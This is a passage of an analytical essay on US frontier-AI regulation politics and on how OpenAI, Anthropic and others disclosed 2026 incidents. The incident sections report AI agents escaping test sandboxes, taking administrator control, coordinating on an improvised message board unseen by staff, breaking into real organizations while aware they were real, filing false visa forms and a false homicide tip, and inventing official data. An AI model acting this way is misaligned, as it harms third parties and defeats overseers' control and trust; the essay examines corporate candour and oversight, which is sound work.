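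Election spending is more revealing. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave $25 million that year, but OpenAI itself has not contributed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

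The two groups soon spent money on opposite sides of Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. By late February it had spent more than $1 million against him, while a committee linked to Public First Action was spending about $450,000 to support him. Meta has also put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

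Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid for opposing campaigns, which makes it very unlikely that frontier developers shared a plan to frighten lawmakers into protecting them. The spending also counts against the idea that transparency laws clearly benefit large developers, because Meta and Brockman would presumably not have opposed laws that clearly helped them. But the spending alone doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs, since a company with that aim would expect its rivals to resist, and some of them did.

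Leading the Future's position also doesn't fit the charge of shutting out small firms. A company that wanted to burden startups with fixed costs should welcome 50 different state laws, because a startup would have to hire lawyers to understand each one. Matt Schruers, chief executive of CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, argues that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would remove that burden. It would also protect large developers from stricter state laws.

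### The proposals of late 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed plans for federal regulation within eight days of each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's plan for describing pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and independent assessors that a working system would need. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's plan called for mandatory tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the plan, and then only on the subjects that law covered.

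Anthropic also wrote a bill, and Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had been promoting the draft's ideas to lawmakers since June. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

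The draft also limits when the government could stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

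Critics in Washington attacked the 50-death figure as a definition of a catastrophic incident, according to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian summary of an Axios article (the headline tells the industry's leaders to stop scaring people). That criticism omits the serious injuries and the $1 billion alternative. The figures come from California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a developer must plan for and tell the public about. In Anthropic's draft, they are instead the minimum that the government must show before it can intervene, so it couldn't block a model that risked 40 deaths and $900 million of damage.

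Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety campaigners were "viscerally angry" because they thought Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. CFO Dive doesn't mention any need to go to court first.

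A confidential first draft is better evidence of what a company wanted than exemptions added during bargaining. Much of this draft protects Anthropic from the government, and it does little to hurt smaller rivals. The company had a recent reason to want such protection. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A company that thought this treatment arbitrary could sincerely want both more safety rules and a judge to supervise their use, but a company that only wanted to look regulated might write the same clauses.

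It is unclear whether the draft's pre-emption of state laws is a reversal for Anthropic, as Dir.bg describes it. Amodei fought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, but that attempt offered no federal rules in exchange. The draft would pre-empt state laws on three subjects that the federal law would itself regulate, so it arguably meets the conditions Anthropic had published in June. The FRONTIER Act originally stopped states from adding obligations on the same three subjects. On 19 November, Trahan announced that stronger state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

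Eleven days later, Amodei took the same position. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Philip Morris, by contrast, threatened to kill a tobacco bill because it lacked such protection.

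The essay of 30 November goes well beyond the three steps Amodei had proposed in September, which were outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. It asks Congress to legislate on five principles, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes in detail:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
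- Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models, and the government could block both release and internal use.
- Evaluators from the government or licensed bodies would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
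- An agency would set levels of capability that no model could exceed without matching safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The last principle differs sharply from the draft bill, which would have let the government act only on imminent risks. Amodei may have listened to the campaigners or become more worried in six weeks. He may also have felt free to promise more in an essay than his company would put in a bill. The revised draft would be much better evidence than the essay, especially if it lets the government block models before a disaster is imminent.

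In an OpenAI memo of the same day, Altman and Brockman ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold. It is harder to say whom this would burden, and how much, because that depends on where the thresholds are and who checks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals as more detailed than those of the other large developers. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

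Congress is also more likely to act than it was when Axios called such proposals pipe dreams. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democrats' decisive midterm victories, along with public concern, have made safety legislation more likely. Companies that ask for strict rules therefore run a greater risk of getting them than they did in the spring, so the November statements are somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

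### Who would fall within the rules

Sacks answered the November essay with the objection about fixed costs described earlier. Hassabis had earlier proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Nadella had praised the idea. In August Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead (Freedom Bunker has the full passage).

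Amodei responded to the objection about costs in the essay itself, writing that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks pointed out that the draft bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while current frontier models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

| Text | Which developers it covers | Who can stop a model |
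|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with the full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody |
| **RAISE Act (New York)** | Those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody |
| **FRONTIER Act (House bill)** | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations | The Commerce Department |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Those above 10²⁵ operations; its June plan adds AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

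Suppose an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would then take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. The cost rises to about $140 million at 10²⁶ and $1.4 billion at 10²⁷. Many venture-backed startups could spend $14 million on a model, and more will be able to exceed 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. Sacks is therefore right that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵, on its own, would eventually cover many companies that are not frontier developers.

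But Anthropic's June plan, as Baker Botts describes it, covered only developers that trained very large models and also had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps both conditions, a startup with $50 million in revenue would have no duties under it, even if it trained a model above 10²⁵ operations. If the bill applies some duties to everyone above the computing threshold, Sacks's objection is much stronger. California's law is similar in that a smaller developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, although it doesn't need a full safety framework.

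VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. If a small model could help someone make a biological weapon, exempting small developers would leave a dangerous gap. The exemption may therefore make the law less useful, even though it weakens the charge of regulatory capture.

### How much compliance would cost

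Official estimates of compliance costs exist mainly for laws aimed at ordinary businesses. In 2019 an assessment for California's Department of Justice put the initial cost of complying with the state's new privacy law at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. A firm of ten people would therefore pay $5,000 per employee, and a firm of 5,000 would pay $400. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. These figures support Sacks's general point that compliance costs can be much heavier for small firms.

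They give little information about what it costs to be a regulated frontier developer. The $20 million a year assumed earlier is probably too high an estimate for publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as the full duties of SB 53 require. Even at that cost, a developer just above the revenue threshold would pay only 4% of its revenue and would be unlikely to close.

CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The $600 billion figure doesn't measure what the laws cost developers.

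Rules that require permission are more likely to protect incumbents than rules that require publication. A startup with enough cash for 18 months would spend a sixth of it waiting three months for a licence, while a large company could keep selling its older models. The licensing agency might also be slow, and it would probably hire experts who had worked for the large developers. Altman's 2023 proposal and the power to block models described in Amodei's November essay could both protect incumbents in this way, though less so if only the largest developers need approval.

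Open-weight models would be the hardest to fit into such a system. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A law that requires every developer to be able to shut down its model would therefore amount to a ban on open weights. Hot Air's columnist argues that American rules wouldn't reach Chinese developers, whose open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American ones. If so, Anthropic would gain little from driving American open-weight developers out of the market, since many of their customers could switch to Chinese models.

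Amodei also wants Congress to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as remote access to data centres from China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, adds that he wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. These are the clearest examples of raising rivals' costs in his programme, because they burden Chinese developers and put almost no burden on Anthropic. Amodei says they would let American companies be careful without losing their lead. Someone who feared an authoritarian superintelligence would also want them.

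The proposed waiting period could help or hurt the leading company. Amodei would apply it to a model that is "significantly more capable", so the effect depends on what the model is compared with. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has, a company in second place could use its new model immediately and catch up while the leader waited. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, every company would wait and the leader would probably stay ahead. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. The shorter wait makes sense for a company that is willing to slow down only if its competitors do too.

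In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to coordinate on limits to unchecked progress and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Presumably he had antitrust law in mind, since competitors who agree to hold back their products act much like a cartel. Such an agreement might reduce the risk of disaster, but it would also give the companies more time to earn money from their existing models. A government agency that set the pace and allowed new companies to enter would be less open to that objection than a private agreement.

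Capture could also happen through the evaluators. Hot Air alleges that Anthropic and its associates have funded most of the organizations capable of judging frontier models, so Anthropic's friends would inspect its competitors. The columnist overstates this, since under the November essay's proposal, evaluators could come directly from the government. But the draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator paid this way could still worry about losing the client the next year.

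California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow its standards. SB 813, from the same year, would as introduced have let developers use a certificate from a state-approved private organization as a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits should prefer SB 813, since AB 1405 offers none.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

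No frontier AI law is old enough for economists to measure its effect on competition. The closest well-studied case is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Like the proposed AI laws, it made companies document what they do and assess risks, and critics predicted it would help the largest technology companies.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this prediction in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from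 suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the other suppliers.

By the end of 2018, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though the change persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The index counts how many websites used each supplier, not how much they paid, so it doesn't show that Google's profits rose.

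In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Websites reduced their connections to outside suppliers, especially the less popular websites. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share in advertising and analytics. Websites outside the law's reach also made cuts, so the law's effect is hard to measure by comparing websites that had to comply with those that didn't. Six months is also too short to show whether new competitors eventually recovered.

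Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect when they studied new entrants. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new apps fell by about half. The law may still have done more good than harm if people valued the privacy they gained, but none of these three studies set out to measure how much they valued it.

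The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These AI laws should therefore harm startups much less. However, in the two studies of websites, small suppliers lost market share partly because their customers dropped them, and a revenue threshold doesn't prevent that. A bank, for example, may consider a regulated developer with a published safety framework safer than an exempt startup. If many customers think this way, a transparency law could strengthen the largest developers even though startups pay nothing to comply.

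## Which failures were disclosed, when, and by whom

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after employees learned of it. Keeping the breach from the public was concealment in the sense used here, though it may not have broken any law.

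Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had complained to the board about OpenAI's security, alluded to the breach on a podcast after the company dismissed him. OpenAI said his complaint was not the reason for the dismissal. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign the no-criticism agreement that Kokotajlo refused at the risk of his shares. It bound them for life and barred them from mentioning that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox, and within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from these agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

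Such agreements can make a hidden failure much less likely to become public. Suppose ten former employees know about a failure, and each independently has a 5% chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 10%.

### The incidents of 2026

In most of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026, AI agents that the companies were training, testing or using internally got into other organizations' computers, or used websites in ways nobody had asked for. The table gives five dates for each case and names whoever told the public first. A dash marks a date missing from the table's sources, which are company reports, parliamentary papers and press accounts.

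| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to victims | Notice to government | Publication | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| **OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal** | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the agency), 19 September (prime minister's office) | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
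| **Anthropic: three organizations** | From April | 24 July | 27 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| **Meta: real systems hacked in tests** | — | — | — | — | August | Meta |
| **Google: three companies** | May | — | — | — | September | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| **Anthropic: US government websites** | May and August (visa forms) | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October (White House) | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the agencies |
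| **Anthropic: Georgia's vote counts** | — | By 9 October | Weeks before the state's name came out | Weeks before the state's name came out | 9 October (unnamed), before the 3 November midterms (named) | Anthropic; Axios named the state |

Little is known about the cases at Meta and Google. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions in one line that Meta and Anthropic both admitted after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported such incidents months after they happened. The date of Google's test and the number of companies it affected come from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item mostly about the Medicare breach. Anthropic's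 earliest incident took place a month before Google's, although the item describes Google's as the first known case of its kind.

The delays are easier to compare if we separate the time before a company knew about an incident from the time it knew but hadn't disclosed it.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Hugging Face** | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
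| **OpenAI: Medicare portal** | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days |
| **Anthropic: three organizations** | About three months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| **Anthropic: US government websites** | About four months for the earliest visa form | One to three weeks at most | One to three weeks |

OpenAI also disclosed six smaller incidents on 16 September, including one in which a model invented figures and presented them as official data. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered some of them on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, so disclosure came 38 to 114 days after discovery.

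### How long OpenAI had known about its agents

The public learned of the Hugging Face case about eight weeks after OpenAI saw the first signs of it, though OpenAI looks very prompt if we count from 20 July. OpenAI acknowledged the earlier signs in its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI shut down and replaced that system, then resumed the tests two days later.

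OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time, which only internal messages could confirm. If that is true, the company failed to communicate internally rather than concealing the danger, since no one who understood it chose to keep quiet.

Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said it had contacted law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July the two companies compared findings, and Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

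By then even a cynical company would have had reason to confess, as explained earlier, so OpenAI's admission on 21 July is weak evidence of its honesty. Its disclosure a day earlier is slightly better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone could have seen the post, but fewer people were looking for it.

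### A case that Anthropic found and published

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reading the records on Thursday 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and it broke into a real organization.

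The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one organization's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic tried to notify the three organizations on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Anthropic published before it had reached the third.

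Outsiders seem to have been unlikely to discover these break-ins, since the earliest had gone unnoticed for three months. The break-ins also made Anthropic look careless, so by the standard suggested earlier, disclosing them is fairly good evidence of candour. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had just shown lawmakers what to ask the other developers. After 21 July, Anthropic could expect someone to ask whether Claude had ever done the same thing, and a false answer would have been dangerous.

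Anthropic also chose its emphasis carefully. Near the end of its disclosure, it lists four differences from OpenAI's case, all in its own favor. It says that it found the incidents through a "proactive review", that its models used access that had been left open instead of breaking out, that the fault was closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the model's values, and that its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real.

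But the same account includes details that a publicist would have cut. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Self-interest can explain the four comparisons, but these details are hard to explain unless someone at Anthropic wanted readers to know what had happened.

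### A case that came out through the Australian government

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

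OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese announced it from New York on 24 September, Australian time.

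The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about it. For the next 29, it knew but did not tell anyone affected. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last 14 days of delay. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement", and the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email, rather than 83, because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

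OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He apologized and said the company had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with incomplete information.

In July, OpenAI published what it called preliminary findings about Hugging Face a day after making the connection, so the need to establish the facts did not delay it then. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare breach. The faster disclosure may also have an innocent explanation, because the Hugging Face attack was much more serious. It involved stolen credentials that someone might still have used, while the Medicare case was one of many minor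 ones found in a review of billions of runs.

OpenAI's choice of a public inbox angered Albanese as much as the delay did. Security researchers often report flaws that way, so a technical team might have used it out of habit, but it was also the channel least likely to reach a minister. In the email, OpenAI plainly stated that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out the model's instructions and had read internal files. It offered a briefing and evidence.

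Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it disclosed something unflattering that the victim had missed. But the risk of exposure had risen since July. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach at least two weeks earlier, and lawyers might eventually have read that record. OpenAI sent the email about two weeks after the subpoena, but we can't tell from the dates whether the two were connected.

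On 16 September, six days after writing to Services Australia, OpenAI announced a new process for reporting incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It promised to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If OpenAI had followed the 12-business-day timetable from 12 August, it would have published the Medicare breach by 28 August. An Australian official noticed at once that the breach wasn't among the six incidents OpenAI published on 16 September. OpenAI may have held it back because the agency was still investigating.

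### What the accounts left out

OpenAI disclosed details of the Hugging Face incident in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the incident to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it said that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On 5 August it told a security conference about the agents' message board. The missed warnings of May and June became public on 26 August, as did the fact that agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in OpenAI's own systems.

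We would expect this sequence from either an honest investigation that kept finding problems or a company that wanted to delay the worst news. OpenAI had a good reason for at least one omission. It did not name the vulnerable software on 21 July, when it was still working with the manufacturer on a fix and naming the software could have helped attackers. Leaving out the missed warnings is harder to excuse, because some employees had known about them since May. On 23 July, two days after the admission, Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

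OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate, and they published their own 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack itself but excludes the earlier warnings and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff overlooked.

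Anthropic faced the most detailed questions. On 10 August, 23 members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, sent Amodei a letter with 17 questions and a request for the records of the three incidents. They asked how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside the limits set for it, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This is the best question in the letter because the answer would show what share of the failures Anthropic knew about had become public.

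Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that it did not address that question at all, or say which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Other questions that he listed as not fully answered were:

- which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones;
- whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the danger;
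- how close Claude had come to obtaining money, which it had tried to do during one incident;
- when staff must report an incident to leaders, victims and the government.

Casar also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had seen suspicious activity before 23 July. Anthropic could not have concealed the break-ins before that date if nobody had noticed anything, but an earlier sighting would contradict the account of a prompt disclosure. He pointed out that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own monitoring would have caught the break-ins.

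Anthropic withheld most of the records to protect the organizations that Claude had broken into. It promised a lightly redacted transcript of one incident and was discussing letting METR review all of the records. This is a reasonable compromise, though Casar was right that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that two newer models, tested in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates".

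### The cases of October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. One of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's website in August and one in May, none of which the department processed. Another had told police in Philadelphia that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic did not name the agencies involved because some had asked it not to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

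More than two months passed between the false tip and the notice, and TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* claims that Anthropic hid the tip from the police for that whole time. But the White House said that Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. If that date is right, Anthropic waited at most about three weeks after learning of the tip.

On 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no unauthorized interaction with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". He said Anthropic would notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any. Anthropic already knew about the incidents on American government websites. Orr's statement was accurate, since the inquiry was about Australia, but his listeners lacked context that emerged three days later.

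Georgia seems to have been less willing than Anthropic to disclose that Claude had bypassed a paywall to read vote counts that the state sells. Claude did not touch voter registration or voting records. Anthropic described the case on 9 October without naming the state. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* cites a person familiar with the matter who told Axios that Anthropic had notified both Georgia and the White House weeks before the state's name came out. According to the same person, the White House urged Georgia to disclose the incident, but the state didn't. With an election approaching, officials may have feared that voters would think Claude had tampered with votes.

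### Deadlines and fines

Developers disclosed most of these incidents although they had no clear legal duty to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, covering death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare breach, so the deadline probably did not apply. Whether it applied to the Hugging Face incident is arguable, because agents had evaded OpenAI's controls.

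New York's RAISE Act will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that signed its code of practice have deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days. It is unclear whether this requirement covers an internal model that nobody in Europe can use. If it does, and Anthropic told the AI Office no sooner than it told the public, Anthropic missed the deadline for its three incidents by a day.

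The newest demand came on 9 October from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up that month to coordinate federal AI policy. It declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage is a mandatory national security duty. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes the group's warning that late reports "will not be tolerated". The group did not say how it would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

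The table applies the real fines to the earlier condition for when hiding saves money. We again assume that disclosure costs the developer $100 million. We also assume that the developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, that regulators impose the maximum fine, and that this fine is the only extra penalty for concealment.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
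|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | $1 million per violation | 99% |
| **RAISE Act** | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 99%, or 97% |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 8% |
| **White House demand** | None specified | 100% |

The American fines are far too small to change a selfish company's decision about a serious failure, but they matter more for a minor one. If disclosure would cost only $1 million, a $1 million fine brings the threshold down to 50%. However, SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most minor incidents. The European fine is large enough to matter, but the Commission has only been able to impose it since August 2026. If a company expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, its threshold would rise from 8% to about 45%.

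By this calculation, OpenAI should have kept quiet about the Medicare breach unless it expected someone to find out. It disclosed the breach, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. OpenAI may have expected disclosure to do it little harm, which would explain the low-key email. It may have feared a much larger penalty than any fine, such as a criminal investigation or the loss of government customers. Or some employees may have thought the victim had a right to know.

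### What disclosure brought on the companies

On the day Casar wrote to Amodei, he led a similar letter to Altman, and 19 House members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with both men, MeriTalk reported. Bernie Sanders called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development. OpenAI also faced the demands from state attorneys general. The Australian government set up a task force to consider whether OpenAI broke the law. The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome.

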